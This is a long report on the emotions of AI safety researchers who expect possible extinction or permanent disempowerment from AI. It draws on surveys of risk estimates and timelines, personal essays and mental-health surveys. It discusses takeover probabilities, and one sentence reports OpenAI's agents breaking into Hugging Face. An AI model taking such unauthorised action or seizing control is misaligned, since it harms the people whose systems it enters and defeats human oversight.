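# How people who think humanity may soon be wiped out feel about it, and why they seldom say so

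## The people and what they believe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A small number of people work full time to reduce such risks, and many of them now worry mainly about artificial intelligence (AI). They think there is a real chance that, within the next few decades, AI systems more capable than humans will kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. They mostly discuss how likely this is, how it could happen and how to prevent it, and say much less about how it feels to believe it.

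Whether the belief is correct is disputed, and this report takes no side. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that research on catastrophic AI risk often meets scepticism, even from experts. (P(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.) But people who expect a disaster have to live with that expectation whether or not the disaster comes.

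### Who they are

The AI safety community is the small group of researchers, policy workers, funders and campaigners who try to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 three years earlier. About 600 of them worked in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The true total is probably higher, because McAleese counted the staff of known safety organisations, and some academics work on the problem without belonging to one. Some members of the community work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies building the most advanced systems. Others work for governments, universities or campaigns such as Pause AI. Campaigners can presumably admit to being frightened more easily than company employees can.

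Much of the community grew out of two older movements. One of them, effective altruism, took shape about fifteen years ago around the principle that people should give their money or time where it will do the most good. Its supporters often compare causes by expected value, the worth of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. By this measure, even a modest chance of extinction can outweigh a certain but local harm. Some supporters are also longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of future generations and consider extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. The movement has no leader. AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development have received much more money for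 years.

The rationalist community formed around a group of blogs, chiefly LessWrong, a forum the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Rationalists try to hold beliefs only as firmly as the evidence warrants, to think in probabilities, and to correct for known biases in human judgement. Yudkowsky had already started the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study how advanced AI might go wrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent AI safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field.

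Outsiders have trouble telling these groups apart. Texas Public Radio's guide for the general public, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), calls Yudkowsky a well-known effective altruist, though he belongs more naturally with the rationalists. The two movements are easy to confuse because many people belong to both and read both LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton argue that the overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. People in this community routinely discuss the probability that the world will end, which would seem strange in most other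 company.

Not everyone in AI safety comes from this background. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, cites a talk in which the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman said that people from these communities are most of those advocating AI safety. Ahmed adds that a growing number of newcomers have no tie to these communities but still have to pass through institutions the communities shaped. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how the field widened further, towards governance and the safety of whole systems, after critics complained that it was too uniform and kept other voices out. Most accounts of how people feel about the risk of extinction, and why they seldom say so, come from the older communities and may not accurately describe, for example, a civil servant who joined last year.

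That core is close-knit. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where some researchers live with, date and socialise with one another almost exclusively. These researchers know plenty of people who take the danger seriously, but any friend they might tell about their terror is quite likely to be a colleague too, or to live with someone who decides on grants.

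### What they expect, and when

In this community, "timelines" means a person's estimate of when AI will match or exceed human abilities across the board, a level usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Members constantly share estimates of the date and the danger. One of the better recent collections is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the Centre for Effective Altruism's small meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers questioned them in February 2026, before the event, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had yet put it to that use.

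| Question | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance of existing (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

The mean risk is well above the median because nine of the 59 people answered 70% or more. Nobody answered below 5%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

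The organisers asked about permanent disempowerment, so the 25% is not the chance that everyone dies. Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose control of their future and never get it back, though they might survive. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, holds a similar view. Replying to Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he wrote that if AI did disempower humanity, humans would more likely than not still exist after 2100, with a probability of perhaps 80% or more. He also suspects that in most such futures people would feel fairly content.

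One commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* was grimmer, putting the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreeing with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt about what would come next. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living, on average across possible cases, and would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying these by the commenter's 35% gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction, and about a one in six chance that any given person alive today would die because of a takeover. Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years afterwards, so the 9% is not a forecast for this decade. The commenter and MacAskill could both have given the survey's organisers a fairly high number while fearing quite different things.

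When people expect AGI affects how they feel at least as much as how large they think the risk is. The survey's median date for AGI was seven years away. A parent of a five-year-old who gave that date expected AGI to arrive when the child was twelve. The organisers did not ask when a catastrophe would follow, and some respondents may think it would take decades, but most expect the period of danger to begin well within their working lives.

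The sample is narrow, as its publishers acknowledge, so the figures may not reflect the views of people outside it. It includes only people who attended a meeting for leaders and agreed to have their answers published. Restricting the meeting to leaders excluded the junior researchers and students who make up much of the field. People who think AGI is far off, or the risk tiny, seldom become leaders in AI safety. The meeting probably also had few specialists in AI ethics, who tend to concentrate on present harms such as biased decisions and mass surveillance.

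Some commenters thought the summit's invitees were a narrow selection, even for the AI safety community. One guessed that they represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. Another listed five camps outside the group's usual outlook, including MIRI, Pause AI and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented. Commenters also contrasted the group with a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. The middle half of the survey's estimates for when work would be fully automated ranged from about 2045 to after 2120, though that question set a stricter standard than the summit's.

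The numbers are a fairly good guide to what influential people in one part of the AI safety community, a group close to the centre of this report's subject, believed in early 2026, but a poor one to the beliefs of AI researchers in general. The respondents answered before that summer and autumn, when OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face and a resignation at Anthropic set off a national argument. Every question was about probabilities, dates or where to direct money and effort, and none was about how the respondents felt.

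A weaker form of the belief has spread far outside the community. In October 2026, TheZvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* cited polling from the analyst David Shor in which 64% of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The same voters ranked AI 22nd in importance among 39 issues, roughly level with crime. People can agree that it is "somewhat likely" AI "could" be a threat without much conviction, and most of those voters can go days without thinking about it, while a safety researcher has to think about it every day.

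### Three ways for a feeling to go unspoken

Hutchinson posted *Feelings about the end of the world* (2026) on the EA Forum on 7 March, two months before asking why longtermists had drifted away from extinction. Hutchinson, who has a young son, describes friends' reactions to the danger, which range from bouts of tears to determined optimism, and asks why people who constantly discuss it say so little about how they feel.

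Hutchinson gives several reasons why people seldom talk about these feelings. They often do not know what they feel, and there are no familiar words and acts for the situation, as there are after a death or a diagnosis. They also fear sounding extreme if they admit to strong feelings, sounding callous if they do not, and opening up without being understood. Hutchinson's own main reason is horror, a wish not to think about extinction or upset anyone else.

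This is the testimony of one person, who did eventually speak. It is still the most complete list of reasons that anyone in the community has offered, and the reasons don't all explain the same kind of silence. People may not speak of a feeling because they never form it, because they avoid it, or because they feel it and hide it.

Hutchinson acknowledges that some people may think about the danger purely intellectually, and finds this unsurprising because minds struggle with things they have never experienced. Someone like that can sincerely put the risk at 25% over lunch and then go back to work, with no feelings about it to confide.

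Turning away, which psychologists call avoidance, is different because the person has some idea of what they are avoiding. Hutchinson knows roughly how advanced AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale, but she has hardly looked into the possibility because the idea of her son suffering without end is "absolutely intolerable".

Psychologists use the term expressive suppression for hiding from other people a feeling that one has. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 caused the argument mentioned above, accused senior people in the industry of this. He wrote that many executives and researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". Coxon is a single witness with a case to make. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also carries a public reply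 from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that people there earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. His reply supports Coxon's claim about the belief but does not show that anyone conceals fear, and Hubinger himself stated the belief openly. Coxon could describe these people's fear because they hid it only from the press, and researchers who also hide it from colleagues would be harder to find.

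On the forums, people who hide their dread, people who don't feel any and people who avoid the subject all write alike. They give a probability and a plan, and don't mention dread. But an invitation to talk may affect them differently. It may relieve someone who has been hiding the feeling. Someone who never had it can only disappoint the friend who asks, or start to wonder what is wrong with them. The invitation could harm someone who avoids the subject on purpose. Hutchinson, for example, fears that staring too hard at the future would break her, and values friends who give her permission to look elsewhere.

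Most of the reasons on Hutchinson's list fit one of the three fairly well. Fear of sounding extreme or callous, or of getting blank looks, is a reason to hide what one feels. Horror is mainly a reason to turn away, although wanting to spare other people is a reason to hide. Not knowing what one feels and having no script are harder to place. People may have the feeling and lack only the words for it. Or they may need a shared idea of what a feeling should look like before they can have it, in which case the missing script prevents them from feeling it as well as from talking about it.

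## The range of feelings people report

People who think the danger is about equally large can feel very differently about it, and they are often upset by something other than what they consider the worst part of an extinction. Hutchinson reasons that the worst part would be losing much of the value the universe could hold over trillions of years, but her feelings are usually about her son, who might not live to grow up.

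### Who people fear for

The spouse of one of Hutchinson's friends recently learned they had a condition with a 1% chance of killing them. The news hit Hutchinson hard, because her greatest fear for nearly all her adult life had been that her own husband would die, and she could not imagine what her friend's family was going through. Yet she is not confident that humanity has even a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI, so by her own estimate her family may be in at least as much danger as her friend's.

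She finds the thought of her husband dying slightly easier to bear if she imagines dying too, but this doesn't help with her son. It helps a little to think that he is a happy child and that it is good he has been alive at all. A friend also pointed out that AI will lengthen the boy's life on average, because it could lengthen it so much if things go well. She found this surprisingly reassuring, though expected-value arguments of this kind usually make extinction look worse.

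Other parents' feelings also centre on their children, but differ widely. One, who lectures on global catastrophes, thinks every day about the risk to a two-year-old son and is not much troubled by it. The boy began life in neonatal intensive care, where his odds of survival were worse. Another learned how serious the threat was only after having a second child. This parent calls it irrational to feel responsible for what the children may suffer, but cannot stop. An engineer in their fifties is fatalistic and unworried about their own death but heartbroken for their children, who are still in middle school.

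The engineer was replying to *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (2025), an essay by Mahajan, a university student who works on AI safety. Mahajan wishes for a time when people could predict their thirties, or at least know whether they would have them. Few of these accounts express plain fear of one's own death much more directly. Hutchinson guesses that other people may be terrified of dying, or angry that humanity would destroy itself for short-term profit, or may truly feel the weight of all the lost centuries. Mahajan grieved for the world as a whole and cried for months at the thought that it might end, but the tears came at the sight of a leaf, a building or a light.

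### The future they had planned

In *Mourning a life without AI* (2025), Jurkovic describes looking at his only pair of winter boots and thinking that he would probably never buy another. He lives somewhere warm, and he doubts that the world as we know it will last more than a decade. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within twenty years. He had hoped to raise a family in a world much like today's, and now expects not to.

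Jurkovic also thinks AI might create a utopia in which people could live for billions of years. Even a modest chance of that makes his expected lifespan enormous, so by his reckoning he is luckier than almost anyone in history. To see whether he could feel lucky, he imagines a button that would kill him with 60% probability and send him to such a utopia with 15% probability. Pressing it has a far higher expected value than a normal life, but he would be very scared to press it. He is glad to be alive now and also sad about the ordinary life he won't have.

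One remedy he considers is that, if humanity survives, technology might let him live out the family life he wanted in a simulation. But the simulated children would either have no inner life, which does not appeal to him, or be real people, whom it would be wrong to raise in a world worse than the one outside.

Some of his readers did not see what there was to mourn. One expected to feel mainly extreme relief if AI went well, because so many people now die too early. Another thought grief made sense only beforehand, while people can see what they will lose but not what will replace it. A third put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at about 1%, and told him he was choosing not to have a family rather than being unable to. Those two disagreed about the forecast, since at such low odds there is very little to grieve over.

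Uncertainty can be upsetting in a different way from loss. Jurkovic knows what he misses, whereas one of Hutchinson's friends struggles with ordinary decisions because they can no longer picture what being a parent will involve at each stage of a child's life. A fifteen-year-old who commented on Mahajan's essay didn't know whether to prepare for exams that might be irrelevant in five years, or whether even high school would be normal.

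### A world that survives but changes

Some people would be distressed even if they were sure that nobody would die. In "The other side of the tidal wave", one LessWrong writer guesses that AI has perhaps a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades, but feels worse than that risk alone would suggest, because the writer finds it hard to imagine life continuing normally even if humanity survives. The post lists things that superhuman AI might end or badly disrupt, including writing, taking pride in a skill, friendships in which people are useful to each other, and being able to tell easily what is conscious. The writer does not trust that the replacements will be good or that the changes will be reversible.

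A few readers felt this even more strongly. One said that a future in which every human skill slowly became a commodity seemed worse, in many ways, than dying suddenly in an explosion. Another was rather excited about the future, provided that people did not all die and kept broad control of the world, and felt ready for the difficulties that would come with so much more health and wealth. Several others mentioned chess, which people still enjoy learning although any computer can beat them. Someone replied that people stay calm about such changes only because they seem remote, and would be much less calm about a smaller but more immediate change, such as having to move to New York City.

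Some people at AI companies also worry that AI will leave humans without a purpose, which is easy to mistake for a fear of extinction. In February 2026 Hieu Pham, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted only that sentence. The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost* also printed what came next, where Pham asks what will be left for humans to do once AI is "overly good" and disrupts everything. In those lines, at least, Pham worries that people will have no purpose and does not mention anybody dying.

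Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described something similar on a smaller scale. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that being good at writing code was part of his identity, and that he was shocked to realise AI systems would do it better. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, clearly fears extinction. But according to LBC's *Anthropic whistleblower warns AI disaster could happen 'before close of decade'*, he left after a gradual and "scary" realisation that his intellectual contributions mattered less and less compared with what AI could contribute.

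Harvey Lederman's essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* is about what would give life meaning if AI spared humanity but did everything better than people do. Scott Aaronson, who published it on his blog, already knew the question very well, but he said the essay made him appreciate the stakes in a new way.

### Vertigo, tears and loneliness

One of Hutchinson's friends compares his situation to walking across a very high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but now and then he looks down and vertigo overwhelms him. He is cheerful by temperament, so he finds this stressful and disorienting rather than harrowing. Another friend finds it more painful and sometimes cries when he has to think through what the future might look like. Hutchinson recognises both reactions in herself. She spends much of her time ignoring the coming changes but periodically takes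 them in, and she was in tears when she finished *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might arrive.

Mahajan describes a sense of freefall. A widely shared chart tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a person would take. When the figure reached four hours, Mahajan was both thrilled and appalled. Over one semester, Anthropic's model Claude went from not understanding Mahajan's homework to doing it easily. This made it possible to finish month-long projects in days, but it also suggested that the problems Mahajan's friends were learning to solve would soon be obsolete.

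Many people also feel alone. Some are surrounded by family and friends who don't expect any great upheaval this decade. Others sympathise both with the people who take the danger seriously and with those who don't, and feel that everyone else has a group to belong to. A writer on the EA Forum thinks the loneliness comes less from disagreement than from one person thinking about the end of the world while the other thinks about something much smaller. Mahajan reports being incredibly lonely in an essay that also mentions hours spent with friends.

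Some reactions are lighter. Hutchinson mentions dark humour about the absurdity of the situation, and a TikTok video on that theme that was well received on her team's Slack. She adds that many of these feelings pass quickly, and that people don't always endorse their feelings.

### Excitement, luck and calm

Some reactions are pleasant, which can be embarrassing to admit. In a 2026 episode of the podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation focused on large global problems, the host Luisa Rodriguez recalled feeling a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real. She felt she had learned something true and important that few others took seriously, and that this gave her a chance to do high-stakes work. She also found the ideas interesting in themselves, almost like good science fiction. She feels "strange and awkward" about having enjoyed it. Therapists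 who treat people in the field told her that the experience is fairly common.

Her guest, Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site clearerthinking.org, was not surprised. He thinks people find it very attractive to believe they have special knowledge on which the fate of the world depends, and that this is not unique to existential risk. Such knowledge can also give a person something meaningful to do and a community that shares the same ideas. But he thinks it can also be frightening for anyone who grapples with how grave the ideas are. His explanation would apply whether or not the ideas were true, so the thrill is not evidence for or against them.

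Excitement can also last well beyond the first discovery. One person about to turn twenty, replying to Mahajan, was a little nervous but much more glad to be alive at this time, even if it meant a brutal death in a few years. The commenter thought missing it would have been the greater tragedy. They considered mass death fairly likely but extinction very unlikely, and hoped to survive. Mahajan takes extinction more seriously, but also feels mostly very lucky to be living through what may be the most important period in history.

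Calm does not always come from low estimates either. A friend of Hutchinson's who has particularly short timelines and thinks doom is likely stays calm and keeps working by deliberately thinking "we will win". Hutchinson herself sometimes feels at peace, with a sense that the world will work itself out, though she admits she has no evidence for this. She puts the feeling down to a natural inclination to expect kindness and happy endings. In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, an EA Forum writer responds to the possibility of short timelines by trying, not always successfully, to protect slow, ordinary pleasures, such as coffee in bed on Sundays and the same pub every other weekend.

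Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, gives better-argued reasons for hope. Mahajan's essay and the comments under it made him worry about the young people reading them, and he replied on New Year's Day with *You will be OK* (2026). He believes the most likely outcome is that most people's lives will improve about as much as they have since pre-industrial times. He concedes that he could be wrong and that nobody has yet solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. But he advises people not to dwell on possible disasters they cannot influence, and says most Americans and Russians managed this during the Cold War.

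Barak's reassurance about extinction may have been sound, but a MIRI employee told him that he had misunderstood what young people were afraid of. The employee said many of them are reacting to the uncertainty itself. They don't know which careers will exist, experts contradict each other, and few have the money to prepare for every possibility. Barak accepted that he had addressed only some of people's worries about AI, and perhaps not the most important ones.

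### People who feel little

In *Letter To Hacim*, Ben Pomeranz writes that he used to think AI had roughly a 5% chance of causing doom, or perhaps more. He concluded that people should work very hard on the problem, but also that everyone would be fine, since things with a 5% chance "never happen", and he felt no actual worry. He could hold both views because he could think the risk called for hard work without expecting doom to happen.

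People who feel nothing have little reason to write an essay about it, so some of the evidence about them comes from other people. Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in his resignation post (translated into Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*) that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic understood it well. But a colleague who seems unmoved may only be keeping quiet.

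### Fear inside AI companies and a government institute

Coxon told the BBC that people who work on AI are "genuinely frightened", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Dnes.bg's fuller account in Bulgarian, *Работещите в сферата на ИИ са "искрено уплашени" за бъдещето на човечеството*, adds that they think about the danger every day while building the technology, and that some are considering buying land because they expect instability. Coxon said they also sincerely want AI to cure diseases and improve everyone's life. Buying land is a sensible precaution against social collapse, but it would offer little protection if AI killed everyone.

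Others give him some support. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him and adds that the dozens of people its reporters had talked to inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months sounded increasingly "spooked". Marks may have meant only that senior staff think the risk is higher, since someone can be very concerned about a danger without being frightened. The mood also varies within companies. In February, Axios had judged that most staff were still optimistic about steering the technology without serious damage to society.

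There are clearer signs of strain at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. According to the *Financial Times*, as relayed by Babel's *Співробітники провідних ШІ-компаній звільняються та йдуть на лікарняні*, several employees had to take sick leave because of stress and are now receiving psychological help. A former employee said the latest jump in AI capabilities particularly worried specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry, partly because AI might now help create viruses unlike any in nature. But four other people blamed the tight deadlines for testing models, so the stress may not all have come from fear of AI.

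### How the feelings change

For some people the danger becomes real suddenly, often long after they have accepted the arguments. One of Hutchinson's friends felt it only when they saw someone in a similar family situation react strongly. Another was low and depressed for a couple of months when AI progressed faster than expected. A commenter on the EA Forum, whose timelines shortened by about twenty years within a few months, sought counselling and compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis that nobody else could share. Antidepressants helped. The commenter still saves for retirement, but also throws more parties.

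The therapists Rodriguez spoke to say that after the early high, some people enter what she calls a "chronic, low-grade emergency state", in which the mind's threat detection never quite switches off. They check the news and social media compulsively and feel that they can't stop working because so little time is left. Greenberg explains that this vigilance prepares a person for drastic action, which is useful in a brief emergency but harms body and mind when it goes on for months. Over the years, the stress can turn into burnout, sometimes in a cycle of frantic work and collapse. These are the impressions of only a couple of therapists, who mostly see people who have come to them for help.

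An earlier clinical account shows how varied the complaints can be. In 2023 a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety published six disguised cases on LessWrong:

- "Alex" quit a job at a company working against ageing, which seemed pointless if AI would soon either cure ageing or kill everyone, and even wondered whether to keep flossing.
- "Bella" felt helpless because nobody knew when AGI would come or how to control it. She grew more anxious when her own therapist treated the fear as irrational.
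- "Chang", who had a tattoo of a paperclip (a symbol of runaway AI in this community), felt alienated from relatives who were only mildly curious.
- "Dmitry", a student, worked on AI safety all the time until he burned out.
- "Ezra" felt less brilliant than everyone else in the field, and every organisation he applied to rejected him.
- "Francesca", an academic, found the arguments for the danger solid but wondered whether she was overreacting, since many leading scientists were unworried.

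Only Bella's trouble is mainly fear of the catastrophe. Dmitry and Ezra could have had much the same experience in medicine or academia, and one reader with no involvement in AI safety claimed to have all six problems. The therapist agreed that none of the problems was unique to AI safety, but saw them far more often in clients who worked in the field than in other clients.

Several people say their worst distress passed even though their view of the danger barely changed. Soareverix, a commenter on Mahajan's essay, read a bleak essay by Yudkowsky at 21, then spent nearly a year burned out and crying at night about the people AI might take away. At 24, Soareverix does AI safety research and still takes the risk seriously, but is much calmer, with only occasional flashes of the old terror. Mahajan still mourns but cries less than before.

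These accounts probably make recovery look more common than it is, because the people who have recovered are the ones with advice to offer. Under the same essay, a 21-year-old student described a semester of depression, an attempt to escape thoughts of the future through romance, and their most miserable Christmas so far. The student had not yet met anyone in their college town who cared about the possibility of extinction, and did not know how long the distractions would keep working.

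## What surveys show about distress and its causes

Individual accounts can't show how common a feeling is. Two small surveys give a rough idea, although neither was designed to measure dread of extinction.

### The Clearer Thinking survey

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg's team at Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation on the EA Forum to take an anonymous survey. It was for people who worked, or had worked, on "high-impact problems" such as existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare and global health. The survey took about five minutes without the optional parts. Respondents knew in advance that it was about psychological challenges, so people with such challenges were probably more likely to take part.

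Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Rodriguez (2026), who discussed the results with Greenberg, puts the number of respondents at about 80. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Greenberg's team gave them a list of problems and asked which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent ticked six. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Greenberg gave these rates:

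| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression (a single item) | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

These rates add up to about four problems per person, so the list probably included others he did not mention. He also reported that 52% thought their difficulties hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately, and that 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

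Greenberg says very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Rodriguez found this surprising in people who had thought of leaving, and asked whether the questionnaires had missed something. Greenberg replied that people can struggle in other ways. Most of these people were functioning, but they rested badly and doubted themselves.

Fear of death, which could mean one's own death or anyone else's, had the lowest of the rates he gave. When people were asked to describe their difficulties in their own words, about 9% mentioned it. People tick more difficulties on a list than they think of themselves, and loneliness and relationship difficulties dropped just as sharply, to about 13% for the two together. The low figure for death therefore need not mean that people were especially reluctant to mention it.

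All the percentages are rough. If 80 people answered the question about death, the standard error is the square root of 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 80, or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, which gives a range of roughly 13% to 31%. The order of the four problems between 54% and 60% could easily change in another sample. This calculation assumes that the respondents were a random sample of the people who do such work, but they were volunteers, and the margin doesn't include any error from that.

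People on the EA Forum soon repeated the figures as evidence about AI safety, but the survey also covered people who work on other causes, and Greenberg did not report results by cause. This matters most for the figure on fear of death. Someone who campaigns against factory farming may feel plenty of distress about their work without expecting the problem to kill their own family. If half the respondents worked on extinction risks and only they ticked fear of death, the rate among them would be 44%. If the fear was spread evenly across causes, the rate would be 22% in each, and the fear might have little to do with extinction.

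The survey also had no comparison group. In a separate study, Greenberg found that some members of the public think about death about five times a day, while others go more than a year without thinking about it. Some of the respondents who ticked the box might have feared death just as much if they had worked in another field.

### Australia and New Zealand

In 2024 the head of an organisation that supports AI safety work in Australia and New Zealand surveyed 37 people there. Unlike Greenberg's respondents, all of them already worked in AI safety (17) or hoped to (20). The head of the organisation first interviewed 35 people for about an hour each, drew up a list of 15 obstacles to their careers, and added two questions about mental health because loneliness and self-doubt had come up often.

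One of these questions asked how often people had felt "lonely or disconnected" while pursuing an AI safety career. Of the 36 who answered, 14 chose "often" or "always". The other asked about "negative emotions (low confidence, self-doubt, fear of failure)", and 18 of 36 chose "often" or "always". The examples in brackets are all worries about oneself, so someone frightened of extinction but confident at work could reasonably have answered "never".

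On a scale from 0 to 5, respondents rated a shortage of well-paid local jobs (3.11) as the worst obstacle, followed by a lack of mentors (3.03) and confusion about how much more they needed to learn (2.72). These answers suggest that finding a place in the field is a large part of the strain. But the organiser set out to study career barriers, and people rarely bring up their fears about extinction in an interview about mentoring. Loneliness may also be worse in Sydney or Auckland than in San Francisco, where there are far more colleagues to meet.

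Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) ran a larger survey of about 125 alignment researchers, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, but its purpose was to learn about the researchers' demographics, personalities and views on technical questions. Estimates of distress in AI safety still rely mainly on the two smaller surveys, of about 80 and 37 people.

### Facing catastrophe, or having a difficult job

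In an EA Forum comment on the Clearer Thinking figures, Kelly Bene, who does not work in AI safety, thought the danger partly explained people's unhappiness. But Bene suspected that AI safety had mostly reproduced the conditions of other high-pressure intellectual work, with long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers. Early-career academics work under similar conditions and report similar rates of distress, without expecting the world to end.

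Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Academics have bad pay, too few permanent posts and little job security. The commenter argued that AI safety is well funded and lacks those problems, so if its workers are just as distressed, something else must be hurting them. The commenter thought the cause was the cumulative effect of working with catastrophe, and compared it to the trauma people can develop from constant exposure to others' suffering.

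Kelly Bene answered that AI safety jobs are less secure than they look. People who run the field's training programmes expected to offer between 2,000 and 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of full-time workers the field had in 2025. Many fellowships last only three to five months, after which the fellow has to apply for something else. A postdoc usually has funding for a year or more at a time. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently between 4% and 7%. It tracked 18 fellows for five months after their funding extensions ended. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for PhDs, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed.

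This is a good reply to the claim that AI safety lacks the ordinary causes of stress, but it does not show that those causes explain the survey's results, because Greenberg did not say how many respondents had short contracts. Some fellowships pay well, as Kelly Bene concedes, and a researcher with a permanent job at a large AI company may never have worried about rent.

### The academic figures

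Kelly Bene used a chatbot to compile the academic figures, and it got some of the sources wrong. Its table lists anxiety symptoms in 39.3% of postdocs and depressive symptoms in 26.5%, and cites a survey of about 7,600 postdocs by the journal Nature. Those numbers come from *Examining the associations between mental health, life balance, work-method autonomy* (Lo, Park and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 117 postdocs in Massachusetts in 2022. The table also cites a review of nine studies for rates of 24% for depression and 17% for anxiety among PhD students. In that review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), the anxiety figure does come from nine studies, but the depression figure comes from 16 studies of 23,469 students.

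The chatbot correctly attributed the finding that 51% of postdocs had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns. Nature collected those answers from volunteers in June and July 2020, when the pandemic had closed laboratories and frozen hiring. An earlier Nature survey of about 6,300 PhD students found that 36% had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their studies, according to Inside Higher Ed.

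A newer and much larger source, *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisörner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026), combined earlier studies of PhD students and postdocs. Optics and Photonics News' *A Mental Health Crisis in Academia* reports that the analysis covered nearly 140,000 people, of whom about 30% had elevated symptoms of depression and about 30% had elevated symptoms of anxiety. Depressive symptoms were two to three times as common as among other people of the same age, and anxiety symptoms were three to five times as common.

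So early-career academics are unusually distressed, but most of these figures cannot be compared with Greenberg's because the researchers asked different questions. His respondents ticked "anxiety" if they thought it was a challenge in their work. Lo and colleagues asked how often in the past two weeks people had felt nervous or on edge, and how often they had been unable to stop worrying. Each answer scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 3 or more counted as anxiety symptoms. Many people who worry about their work would score below that. The figures of 54% in one survey and 39% in the other could therefore come from equally anxious groups, or the group with the higher figure could be calmer but more willing to tick a box.

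Greenberg's remark about clinical disorders is a better basis for comparison. If "very few" of his respondents reached the threshold for anxiety or depression on a standard questionnaire, they were doing better than the PhD students, of whom 24% had significant depressive symptoms. Satinsky and colleagues caution that such questionnaires give about twice the rate of depression that full clinical interviews would, but this should be true for any group that fills them in. The comparison is some evidence against the idea that facing extinction does exceptional damage. But Greenberg gave no percentage and did not name the questionnaires, and severely depressed people may have ignored the invitation or already left the field.

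In the Clearer Thinking survey, 45% had considered leaving or just cutting back, while 51% in Nature's survey had considered leaving research, a narrower question. The academics again seem, if anything, worse off, though the pandemic may account for some of the gap.

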